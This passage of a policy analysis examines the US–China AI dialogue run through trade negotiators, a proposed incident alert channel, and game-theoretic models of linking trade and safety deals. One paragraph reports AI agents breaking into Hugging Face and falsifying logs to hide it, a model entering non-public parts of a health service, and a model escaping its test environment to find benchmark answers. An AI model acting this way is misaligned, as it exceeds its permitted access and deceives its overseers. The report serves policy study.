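The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute, but the Shenzhen summit went ahead on 19 November. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, and the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI and drug control. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Beijing blames the new curbs on divisions within the administration and wants to protect its relationship with Trump. If she is right, China had a reason to keep the AI talks going that had little to do with AI safety, because its officials wanted Trump's help against the hardliners in his own administration.

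The summit's main result on AI was the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. Bessent's wording shifted as he described it on television the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start without a person involved.

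These are different promises. Suppose a general approves an attack by a hundred drones, and software then picks each target without further human approval. The attack would satisfy the last version but break the first. The two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

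Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the pledge, which is plausible as long as its terms stay this loose.

### The missing November session

The September texts promised another AI meeting by the end of November. As of 4 December, neither government had announced a separate session of AI officials, and press coverage described none.

Whether they missed the deadline depends on what counts as a meeting. The Korea Times had taken the American text to refer to the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. The American text uses the word "exchange", which could reasonably describe a conversation between presidents. The Chinese text uses "round", which fits less well because it suggests delegations and an agenda.

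The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, a week after the chip curbs, and discussed product rules and market access, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry announced both meetings, as it had the September AI session, so it would probably have announced a second AI session too. A private meeting is possible, but more likely the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen and their officials did not hold a separate session.

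The curbs are one possible cause, but the evidence also fits others. The farm talks went ahead, so Chinese officials were still willing to meet American ones. There may have been no staff assigned to organise a meeting of the AI dialogue in a month that also included a summit and the first meetings of a new trade body.

### Tariffs, robots and the January deadline

Relations worsened at the end of November, when the Trump administration announced plans for new tariffs of 20 percent on Chinese goods. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*, a Bloomberg report, says that the rate matched an earlier understanding with Beijing, but that Washington had warned it could double the rate if trade talks collapsed. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that the tariffs would also apply to the European Union, India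 and 11 other economies. Washington's official complaint was excess factory capacity, which Guo Jiakun called a false premise, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*.

On 30 November the Chinese government imposed worldwide export controls on certain advanced robots and their components, citing national security. Hours later, three US departments and agencies warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China and accused Beijing of having "weaponised its control of rare earth supplies".

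The Chinese commerce ministry replied on 1 December by complaining that the US communications regulator had introduced more than 20 measures against China since Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025. It also objected to the new limits on renting overseas computing power, which it said were meant to suppress Chinese AI. The ministry urged Washington to stop imposing restrictions and work towards a stable relationship. The Business Times' account of the statement includes no threat to end the AI dialogue.

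Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The published plans for that meeting concern trade. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the two presidents would probably make the final decisions there on the $30 billion tariff cuts and the truce. If they do not extend the truce, it will expire on 10 January, days after a new US Congress takes office. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that they were signalling a push for stricter controls on advanced AI chips.

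### A senior sponsor with a small staff

The first argument for putting AI safety under the trade negotiators is their access to the president. Bessent has Trump's authority to lead the trade negotiations, and Asia Society credits him with a long-standing interest in AI. His talks with He Lifeng had reached an eighth round by September, and the presidents met three times between May and November. A safety proposal can therefore reach people able to approve it, and a missed session delays progress by months instead of years. The Geneva dialogue had no such timetable and never met again.

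Both governments also need the trade channel for reasons unrelated to AI. China wants tariff relief and fewer chip controls, and the United States wants rare earths and farm sales. These goals give officials a reason to keep meeting when relations are bad, which a stand-alone safety dialogue might not do.

The main weakness of this arrangement is a lack of expertise. Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate the many agencies that want to take part. It also describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand how to test advanced models rarely have the power to make commitments, and the officials who have that power don't understand the testing.

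The clearest American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that has the government's deepest expertise in testing commercial AI models. It works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, but only through voluntary agreements, and it cannot stop a model's release. The White House removed CAISI's new director in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its test results while the government carried out a new executive order.

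That order creates another obstacle to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November. It sets up a process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models, with up to 30 days of voluntary access before release, and the tests are classified. American officials can still discuss general practice with their Chinese counterparts, such as when in development to test a model, but they are unlikely to share the tests that matter most for security.

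China has a similar gap. Several ministries, the security services, the military and a network of research institutes share responsibility for AI, but Asia Society finds no body with clear authority to assess the most advanced models. If CAISI did join the talks, it would be unclear whom it should meet.

The agencies involved in the dialogue also have roles in the trade dispute. The US Commerce Department tests models through CAISI and writes the chip controls through BIS. China's commerce ministry speaks for the trade consultations and also threatened the November countermeasures. These links could help if the two governments wanted to trade chips for safety commitments, but they are a liability in a narrow technical discussion, because each side has grounds to suspect that the other is using the talks to learn about its controls or get them lifted.

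Asia Society suggests starting with dangers that both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It adds that nuclear, biological and chemical risks might be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants weapons knowledge to spread to others. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for such risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so the American side has experience to draw on. Asia Society expects a workable set of channels to take at least one to two years to build, a period that would include many more trade deadlines.

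A senior sponsor does not guarantee that the dialogue will last, either. Asia Society attributes the end of the Geneva channel mainly to its reliance on generalist diplomats and White House staff. The new administration's lack of interest in 2025 was probably at least as important, and having technical staff might not have changed that. The current dialogue is similarly vulnerable because it depends on Bessent, and a successor at the Treasury might see AI safety as a distraction from tariffs.

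### What a broken truce would do

China could respond to the end of the truce by cancelling the AI sessions. Skipping a discussion about AI testing would do Beijing little harm in the short run, whereas restricting rare earths hurts Chinese exporters and invites higher tariffs. The 2022 and 2024 suspensions over Taiwan suggest that Chinese leaders are willing to use talks in this way.

A trade crisis could also produce more meetings between Bessent and He, since they would be the ones to resolve it. The greater danger in that case is that they would neglect AI. It got one sentence in Xinhua's report on New York, when relations were fairly good. With tariffs about to double, the negotiators might not discuss it at all.

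The events of November suggest that the dialogue can withstand a moderate shock. The summit and the farm talks went ahead after the chip curbs, and the Chinese readout still included a promise to cooperate on AI. China answered American pressure with trade measures, including the robot controls, and left the dialogue alone. But Beijing had strong reasons to be patient, because the truce was still in force and another meeting with Trump was a few weeks away. Garcia Herrero advised Chinese officials to negotiate intensively before Miami and to avoid new rare earth controls, which she thought would destroy the truce. China may be less restrained once the deadline has passed.

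The dialogue has held one confirmed session and has so far produced discussion and promises. The two governments have agreed to create an incident channel, Bessent expects an exchange on testing, and the presidents have a loosely worded understanding on military AI. No official has announced a joint test, a shared definition or a way to check any of these commitments.

Delivery has been slow on trade as well as AI. The tariff cuts agreed in September still had no start date after the Shenzhen summit, even though they cover ordinary goods and a body was created to handle them. But the trade negotiators have at least produced commitments that outsiders can count, such as the Boeing order and 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years. On AI, the easiest promise for outsiders to check is the incident channel, because they only need to find out whether it has staff at both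 ends.

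## The incident channel and how a trade dispute could stop its use

Neither country has yet announced staff for the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September 2026. Bessent had proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan five days earlier, in a proposal that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). A week after the summit, he was still describing a notification process as something he planned to propose (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He mentioned the channel again in November but gave no start date (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*). In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*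 (2026) does not mention the channel.

A hypothetical case shows what the two governments would have to build. An American company is training an AI agent to find security flaws in a mock network. Someone has misconfigured the barrier between that network and the internet, and overnight the agent gets through it, finds a leaked password and logs in to the server that schedules cranes at a Chinese port.

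Recent accidents resemble this. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. OpenAI also said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, with no sign that it had reached patients' records. A Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, escaped its test environment and looked up benchmark answers on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Virtual Fireside*. Either country could therefore have reason to notify the other.

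### What the company tells its government

The company has to notice the break-in, which takes longer if an agent falsifies logs, and then tell officials. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

Incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In the United States, the government's reviews of models are voluntary, though Bessent said in an interview on *The Axios Show*, reported by Brown, that the administration reserves the right to step in if a laboratory presses ahead despite safety concerns. The company in the example could call its usual contacts at CAISI, but those ties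 are voluntary too.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees security assessments of models before release. The 2025 National Emergency Response Plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, but this listing does not in itself require a company to report a runaway agent within hours.

If the company does not report the incident, Washington has nothing to send, and the port's security staff find an intruder with American network addresses and no explanation. Elmgren and Koh accept that governments' limited knowledge of incidents at home could cause confusion between them. They still want the channel built now, because AI risks are growing quickly and reporting systems may take too long to mature. That is reasonable, provided officials on both sides understand that incidents can happen without being reported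 through the channel.

### Whether the break-in counts

American officials now have to decide whether to warn Beijing. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Outside experts have proposed several definitions.

Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on events that cause grave physical damage or economic loss, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers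 life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems such as a model's gradual loss of accuracy.

The table applies these descriptions to three invented events. Triolo and Chan were describing likely triggers to a reporter, not drafting a rule, so their columns show only what an ordinary reading of their words implies for each event.

| Event | Triolo | Chan | Elmgren and Koh |
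|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the port's files and changes nothing | Warn | No warning | No warning |
| The agent accidentally shuts down a hospital's computers | Warn | Warn | Warn if the response has to be large |
| Thieves steal an advanced model and copies spread worldwide, with no attack yet | Not covered | No warning yet | Warn |

A low threshold for using the channel would produce more notices, including more embarrassing ones, but staff on both sides would get used to handling them. With a high threshold, the channel could go unused for years, and staff might first use it in a serious emergency. Elmgren and Koh try to avoid this tradeoff with three tiers of use and regular exchanges outside emergencies.

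Deliberate attacks are harder to define. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Identifying an attack requires judging intent, which the two governments have failed to do together before. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 they promised not to support cyber theft carried out "with the intent of" helping their own companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent. A threshold based on effects both sides can observe, such as a stopped crane or a copied file, would avoid that argument. Elmgren and Koh would send clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. In the first hours, though, the port's staff could not tell a failed training exercise from an American intelligence operation.

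Bessent said each government would use the channel to warn the other of serious incidents involving "its" models, but a model that anyone can download does not stay in one country. If a gang in a third country adapted a Chinese open model to attack an American hospital, the two governments could disagree about whether China had anything to report. Bessent himself worries about such models, and said on *The Axios Show* that many Chinese models are 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones, lack guardrails and can go anywhere in the world.

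Some dangerous events would involve no break-in. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes a false AI-generated intelligence report that almost started a war between Washington and Beijing in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran. None of the three descriptions clearly covers such a mistake inside one side's own military.

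### Sending the message

Suppose the agent starts changing crane schedules and Washington decides to warn Beijing. It could use the secure presidential phone link set up in 1998 or the Defense Telephone Link agreed on in 2008, both described in War on the Rocks. But a call on the defence line needs 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh, and nobody on either line specialises in AI.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel with technical support from CAISI. They would pair State with the Chinese foreign ministry, backed by the CAC, or put the CAC in charge so that warnings reach technical staff without first going up the political hierarchy. State already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which grew out of the US–Soviet hotline. Washington and Moscow created the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed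 them that ordinary diplomacy was too slow. According to Lawfare, Soviet diplomats in Washington had been sending messages by telegraph runner. The risk reduction centres followed in 1987, and in 2013 the two governments extended their role to cyber crises.

Triolo also thinks the job needs dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Apart from any new regulator, these organisations already exist, but neither government has announced an order giving any of them this job.

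### Getting an answer

The Chinese official who receives the warning has to find the port's network engineers, confirm that the agent is there and get permission to say so. Getting permission may be the hardest step. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the embassy bombing of 1999 and the air collision of 2001, according to Elmgren and Koh. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the defence line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

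The US–Soviet line has a better record. American leaders used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and President Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The comparison slightly favors the US–Soviet line, though, because the 1967 and 1973 wars were between other countries, while the crises of 1999, 2001 and 2023 were clashes between the United States and China. Chinese leaders may have thought that answering would look weak. An American AI agent out of control in a Chinese port would be more like these direct clashes.

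Zhao, an expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), said that Beijing typically prefers private, bilateral contact when it genuinely fears escalation. If so, the missed calls were deliberate. Chinese leaders would then take a call about a runaway agent if they feared the agent more than they wanted to register a protest.

The same question arises when China has something to report. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China takes Chinese concern about AI seriously, but in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she suggests, based on Beijing's handling of COVID-19, that it would withhold information after a major incident. Her prediction relies on one case from a different field.

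None of the missed calls was about trade. The best recent test is November's chip rule, which both the foreign and commerce ministries protested, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days after the rule came out, Xi was still asking for more communication on AI safety. But that was an easy request to make, and the channel has not opened, so it could not have been suspended.

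### How decoupling adds reasons for silence

In the reverse case, a Chinese company's agent breaks into the billing system of an American hospital, and officials in Beijing have to decide whether to warn Washington. Decoupling gives them several reasons not to. The conditions behind those reasons are documented, but their effect on warnings is inferred, because the channel has never carried one.

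Chips are probably the most awkward trade dispute for the channel. A useful warning would include the network addresses the agent was using. If it was running on Nvidia chips that the company rented in a Malaysian data centre, those addresses could lead American investigators to the site. The November rule restricts such remote access, so the warning could become evidence in an export control case. The rule and China's objections to it are on record, but there is no record showing that a Chinese official would withhold a warning because of them, though someone in Beijing has probably thought of it. This motive should weaken as Chinese firms move to domestic chips.

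The company also risks sanctions, because a break-in at a hospital could give BIS grounds to add it to the Entity List. Again, BIS's power to do this is documented, but any deterrent effect on reporting is a guess. On *The Axios Show*, Bessent said that Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American developer Anthropic, and he used the episode to make a point about how powerful Chinese models are. A Chinese company could reasonably expect officials to use its own accident in the same way.

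American firms have a similar worry about their technology. To explain how an agent escaped, a company may have to describe the agent's capabilities, and Trump does not want to share the American lead with China. Chan expects that exchanges would have to start with nonsensitive technical information, and that distrust could hinder even those.

Fear of spying could also discourage replies. In the port case, an American official who asks whether the agent is still on the scheduling server is also asking China to confirm what the port runs and how quickly its staff can spot an intruder. The suspicion is well documented. China's minister of state security warned in September that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the government, and accusations of espionage have surrounded Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.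 No one has shown that fear of spying would stop a particular reply, but of the reasons for not replying, it is the most likely to affect both governments at once.

### Design choices that would help

Elmgren and Koh want the channel to be voluntary, limited to technical facts and closed to arguments about blame. The two governments could go further and agree on a short first message covering when the agent got out, which systems it may have reached, how it behaves and how to block it. The make of chip, the data centre's location and the company's name could wait. This would ease the chip and sanctions problems but make the warning somewhat less credible, since a message with so little detail might look like a cover story. The message would still have to include some network addresses, because the receiver needs them to block the agent.

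The governments could also promise not to use a warning as evidence in licensing or sanctions cases. China would have reason to doubt that promise, because BIS could seek the same evidence elsewhere after reading the warning.

No obvious American host for the incident channel is free of ties to the chip dispute. The Treasury and the State Department both helped draft the November curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS. The practical remedy would be to keep the staff who read warnings separate from the officials who write controls, and to tell China how that separation works.

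Regular meetings would help too, but either government could cancel them during a dispute. The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other, and the two navies met each year to review what had gone wrong. The United States and China signed a looser counterpart, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in 1998. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the 1998 agreement as the model for a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. Yet the meetings under the 1998 agreement were among the military contacts that China suspended in August 2022.

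An alert line should therefore work even when the meetings stop. Elmgren and Koh point out that China never formally suspended the defence line in 2022, but made it effectively unusable by cancelling the military talks around it. If technical staff exchanged weekly test messages without holding meetings, Beijing would have less to cancel and Washington would quickly notice if replies stopped. The warnings should also be written. Austin's call achieved nothing because it needed someone to answer. The port's engineers could still learn from a written message which connections to cut, as long as the recipient passed it on.

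## When linking trade and safety makes a deal possible, and when it prevents one

The United States and China could run a channel for reporting AI incidents without settling the chip dispute, because both would gain from early warnings and neither would give up much. A limit on AI development is harder to agree on. The country that is behind in AI may see the limit as a loss and want something in return, such as chips. Negotiators call it linkage when progress on one issue depends on concessions in another.

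### Why governments link issues

A country that is strong on one issue can link it to others to win concessions on them. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, thought this motive explained most of the highly publicised cases of linkage in their time. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they added a second motive, which is that two countries with different priorities can both gain by trading concessions.

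The European Union uses linkage both to punish and to reward developing countries that receive its lower tariffs, according to *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018). It can withdraw the lower tariffs from a country that breaks conventions on forced labour. It also offers extra cuts to vulnerable countries that ratify agreements on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring.

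*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding an issue can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals both sides prefer to no deal. Adding or removing an issue can also shrink or eliminate that zone.

Haas's *Why Collaborate?* argued that governments redefine issues, and link them, as their knowledge and objectives change. AI chips are an example. Once officials understood how much computing power advanced models need, the chips became a military concern as well as an export, and something that a safety agreement might count.

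### A package that both sides accept

Suppose China opened its largest training runs to inspectors and the United States eased its chip controls. The table gives illustrative scores for how much better or worse off each measure would leave each country, with zero for no deal.

| Measure | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections alone | 2 | −1 | China refuses |
| Chip easing alone | −1 | 3 | The United States refuses |
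| Both together | 1 | 2 | Both accept |

Each government gives up something it values less for something it values more. The United States could in principle pay China to accept inspections, but Conconi notes that governments rarely use direct cash payments in such deals.

The package works only if each side gains more than it loses. If American officials put the loss from easing controls at 3 instead of 1, the US total falls to −1 and they refuse, however much China wants the deal.

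The Americans also have to believe that China will comply. Suppose inspections that China evades are worth nothing to the United States. If American officials think there is an 80 percent chance that China will keep its promise, the package is worth 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6 to them. At 40 percent it is worth −0.2, and they refuse. They break even at 50 percent. Better verification would therefore make the trade itself easier to agree on, even if China's intentions stayed the same.

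### A package that spoils a good deal

Now suppose the safety measure helps both countries, as an incident channel might, and China adds a demand for unrestricted sales of advanced chips.

| Measure | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety deal alone | 1 | 1 | Both accept |
| Trade demand alone | −2 | 3 | The United States refuses |
| Both together | −1 | 4 | The United States refuses |

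If China insists on the package, it loses a safety deal it could have had. The package has a higher combined score than the safety deal, 3 against 2, but it divides the gains in a way that prevents agreement. China could fix this by offering another concession, such as a guaranteed supply of rare earth magnets. If that shifted more than 2 but less than 3 points to the United States, both countries would do better than under the safety deal alone. Without such a concession, the negotiators should drop the trade demand.

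China might still have a reason to make the demand, because it doesn't know how much the United States values safety. If the American score for the safety deal were 3, the package would leave the United States with 1, and it would accept. China would get 4 instead of 1. Even if a refusal would end the talks, making the demand gives China a higher expected score whenever its officials put the chance of acceptance above one in four. American negotiators could take the same gamble by demanding farm purchases in return for agreeing to warnings they already want.

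New knowledge can change the scores. If another shock like Anthropic's Mythos announcement convinced Chinese leaders that inspections would protect China too, their score for inspections would rise from −1 to above zero. They could then accept inspections without getting chips, so the United States would not need to offer any.

### Enforcing a deal over time

No higher authority can punish a government that breaks an agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that governments therefore face two problems. They first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then each has to resist the temptation to cheat on it.

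Suppose a deal is worth v points to each government every year, and one violation ends it for good. Governments care less about later benefits, so let d be the value today of one point received next year. A government that cheats loses benefits from next year onwards worth v × (d + d² + d³ + …) = v × d/(1 − d) today. It does better by keeping the deal if this loss exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

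| Deal | Yearly value (v) | Gain from cheating | Future value if d = 0.7 | Future value if d = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 2.3: fails | 1.7: fails |
| Trade | 3 | 4 | 7.0: holds | 5.1: holds |
| Both joined | 4 | 7 | 9.3: holds | 6.8: fails |

At d = 0.7, the safety deal fails by itself, while the trade deal holds with 3 points to spare. If the governments agree that cheating on either deal ends both, a cheater might as well break both at once. Doing so gains 7 but loses 9.3, so the surplus from trade is enough to sustain the safety deal.

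*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) developed this pooling argument for companies that compete in several markets. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) illustrates it with two firms that want to keep prices high. They can do so in one market if d is at least 0.5, and in a second market, where they discount the future more heavily, if d is at least 0.707. When they pool the two markets, a d of 0.618 is enough for both.

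Linking two deals helps only if one has enforcement power to spare. Two copies of the safety deal would have a combined future value of 4.7 against a cheating gain of 6, so both would still fail. Bernheim and Whinston proved more generally, and Conconi restates for governments, that linkage adds nothing when the countries are alike and the issues are alike and independent. Two weak AI pledges would therefore do little to support each other.

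Pooling can also make the stronger deal more fragile. In the example, the trade deal holds on its own if d is above about 0.57, but the joined deal needs d to be above about 0.64. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão 2002) found a related drawback in a model of trade and environmental agreements. When the two policies are independent and governments already cooperate as much as they can enforce, linkage strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. Countries might get stricter environmental standards, for example, but higher tariffs.

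Chips and AI safety are linked, however. Chips that China bought under the trade deal could power a secret training run, so breaking both deals at once might gain China more than 7. If it gained 10, the joined deal would fail even at d = 0.7. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) studies cases where cheating on several issues at once gains more than cheating on each separately. It finds that governments can cooperate more easily if they hand the issues to independent agencies, because this makes it harder to cheat on everything together. The current US–China dialogue instead puts Bessent and He Lifeng in charge of both issues.

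### Disputes from outside the deal

The last column of the table adds a one-in-ten chance each year that some other dispute, perhaps over Taiwan, ends all cooperation. Spagnolo notes that a constant risk can be built into the discount factor, which here falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The joined deal then fails, 6.8 against 7, while the trade deal alone survives. The yearly risk above which each deal fails is about 9 percent for the joined deal and about 18 percent for the trade deal. At a 10 percent risk, governments that insisted on the joined deal would lose a trade agreement they could have kept.

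Nobody knows the real risk. China's suspensions of talks over Taiwan never ended all cooperation, so they can't supply a figure.

In this example, negotiating safety separately (compartmentalization) protects the trade deal, but the safety deal still fails, even without outside shocks. Inspections could make the safety deal hold, because a government caught cheating within a month gains less than one that goes undetected for a year. If faster detection cut the gain from cheating from 3 to 2, the safety deal would hold at d = 0.7 without being linked to trade, because the future value of cooperation, 2.3, would exceed that gain.

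Fearon's model supports the same conclusion. Any agreement is easier to enforce when violations are detected sooner, and governments have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. If Chinese and American officials put little effort into discussing limits on AI, they may doubt that anyone could verify compliance, whatever they think of each other's chip policies.

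### False alarms

Governments can also mistake an accident for cheating. Thomas gives an example with two markets, each with a one-in-four chance of a fall in demand that looks like a rival's secret price cut. If the firms treat the markets separately, cooperation survives in both 56 percent of the time, in one 38 percent of the time, and in neither 6 percent of the time. If they link the markets so that trouble in one ends cooperation in both, cooperation survives in both 56 percent of the time and collapses in both the other 44 percent.

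Thomas admits that these strategies are too simple. Firms could respond mildly when one market looks bad and save the harshest punishment for when both do. In his fuller model, though, linking a market where everyone can see what happened to one with misleading signals may not raise profits at all. Trade and AI safety differ in the same way. Exporters notice a new tariff immediately, but a government that finds a foreign AI agent on a port's network may not know whether it is an accident or an attack. If it suspended chip licences after every such discovery, it would often punish accidents.

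### Why a lasting deal can take longer to reach

Governments that care more about the future have less reason to cheat on a deal, but they may take longer to reach one. In the bargaining stage of Fearon's model, each government holds out for its preferred version of the deal, and both go without the benefits until one gives in. If neither gives in at once, halving the rate at which governments discount the future doubles the expected delay, because each side expects to live with the terms for longer and so has more reason to hold out for better ones.

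Fearon found that governments reach agreement sooner when the benefits will last only a short time. This suggests that a permanent settlement covering both chips and AI could take years. The US–China trade truce is short and renewable. A one-year exchange of chip licences for inspections would likewise lower the stakes of the negotiation, though both governments would have less reason to keep their promises as the year ended.

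Fearon also found that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the country with the worse terms is more tempted to break them. Suppose, in his formula, that a deal produces a benefit of 1 a year for the two governments to split, that cheating brings in 1.5 a year until the other side notices, and that having no deal leaves each side worse off by 0.2 a year. An even split can then survive a detection delay about twice as long as an 80–20 split can. This supports linking trade and safety when a safety agreement would restrict China much more than the United States, since a concession on chips could make the terms more even.

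### What the examples leave out

All three examples treat each country as a single decision-maker. In the first package the United States gains 1 overall, but the officials responsible for chip controls would bear the loss while others benefited from inspections. Limão shows that a linkage can raise a country's total welfare and still create enough losers to block it. The US administration could probably staff an incident channel with little help from Congress, but a chip package would involve the incoming Congress, where Democrats have signalled that they will push for stricter controls. In China, security agencies could object to foreign inspectors in data centres even if the commerce ministry wanted the chips.

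Adding issues also makes negotiations slower and costlier. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that Tollison and Willett, as well as Sebenius, recognised this even though they pioneered the case for linkage.

The scores also assume that both sides measure from the same starting point. China's score of 3 for chip easing is measured from today, with the controls in force. Chinese officials might measure from before October 2022, when their companies could buy these chips freely. By that measure, the United States would only be returning what it had taken, and China would gain nothing from the package while having to accept inspections. They might also fear that accepting would encourage Washington to impose new controls whenever it wanted another concession. American officials could raise the same objections to making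 concessions for rare earths. Tollison and Willett's two motives are hard for negotiators to tell apart, because an offer to withdraw a threat looks like an exchange to the country that made the threat.

Each government knows its own priorities but has to guess the other's, which may be the most serious complication in linking trade and safety. Once chips are available in return for safety commitments, a Chinese official who admits to fearing runaway AI reduces what China can demand for those commitments. American officials have a similar reason to exaggerate how much easing export controls would hurt the United States. Linkage can therefore discourage the frank discussion of risk that safety talks are supposed to produce.

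Fearon analysed a version of his model in which each government knows how much it loses without a deal, but not how much the other loses. The less a government loses, the longer it holds out. If losses range from 1 to 2 on his scale and the discount rate is 10 percent a year, a government with a loss of 1.5 would hold out for about four years and one with a loss of 1.2 for about eleven. The figures are illustrative, but a delay of even a few years matters a great deal when the technology is changing as fast as AI.

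### Conditions for linking and for separating

| What to ask | Linkage is better if | Compartmentalization is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from the safety measure alone? | One side loses, and a trade concession can cover its loss | Both sides gain |
| Can the safety deal be enforced alone? | No, but the trade deal has enough surplus to support it | Yes, because inspectors would catch cheating quickly |
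| How often do outside disputes interrupt cooperation? | Rarely | Often, and officials can shield the safety talks |
| Can governments tell cheating from accidents? | Usually | Seldom |
| Who has to approve? | Leaders who can deliver both concessions | Different groups, some of whom would block the trade part |

Incident warnings, exchanges of test methods and the pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons probably benefit both countries even without a trade deal attached. The two governments should keep these out of the chip dispute, since adding a trade demand can only put them at risk. The judgment that both sides benefit is an estimate, and Chinese leaders might privately value warnings less.

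Verified limits on training are more likely to need linkage, because China would be accepting a ceiling while behind. Linkage is also hardest to carry out for these limits, because complying would be burdensome, violations would be hard to see, and the chips offered in exchange could help a government cheat. Conconi reports a similar difficulty in research on trade and the environment. Making trade agreements conditional on environmental ones tends to help when the environmental stakes are small compared with the trade stakes. It can backfire when compliance is expensive and countries cannot easily benefit from limits that others accept, because staying outside both agreements becomes attractive.

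The order of concessions matters too. In a model by the economist Brian Copeland, which Conconi summarises, countries that export polluting goods want to settle free trade first, because they can then bargain over pollution from a stronger position. Washington would give China a similar advantage if it permanently eased chip controls before discussing inspections, and it could still withhold the chips if China accepted permanent inspections first. The governments could reduce both risks by exchanging chips for inspections in small steps, with each batch of licences following a completed inspection, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped.

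## What past arms control shows about economic conflict

Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through a committee known as CoCom. During those years the United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements limiting nuclear missiles, so a long-running technology embargo does not by itself prevent arms control. Results were more mixed when governments linked arms talks to trade or other disputes.

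### Nixon's linkage and SALT I

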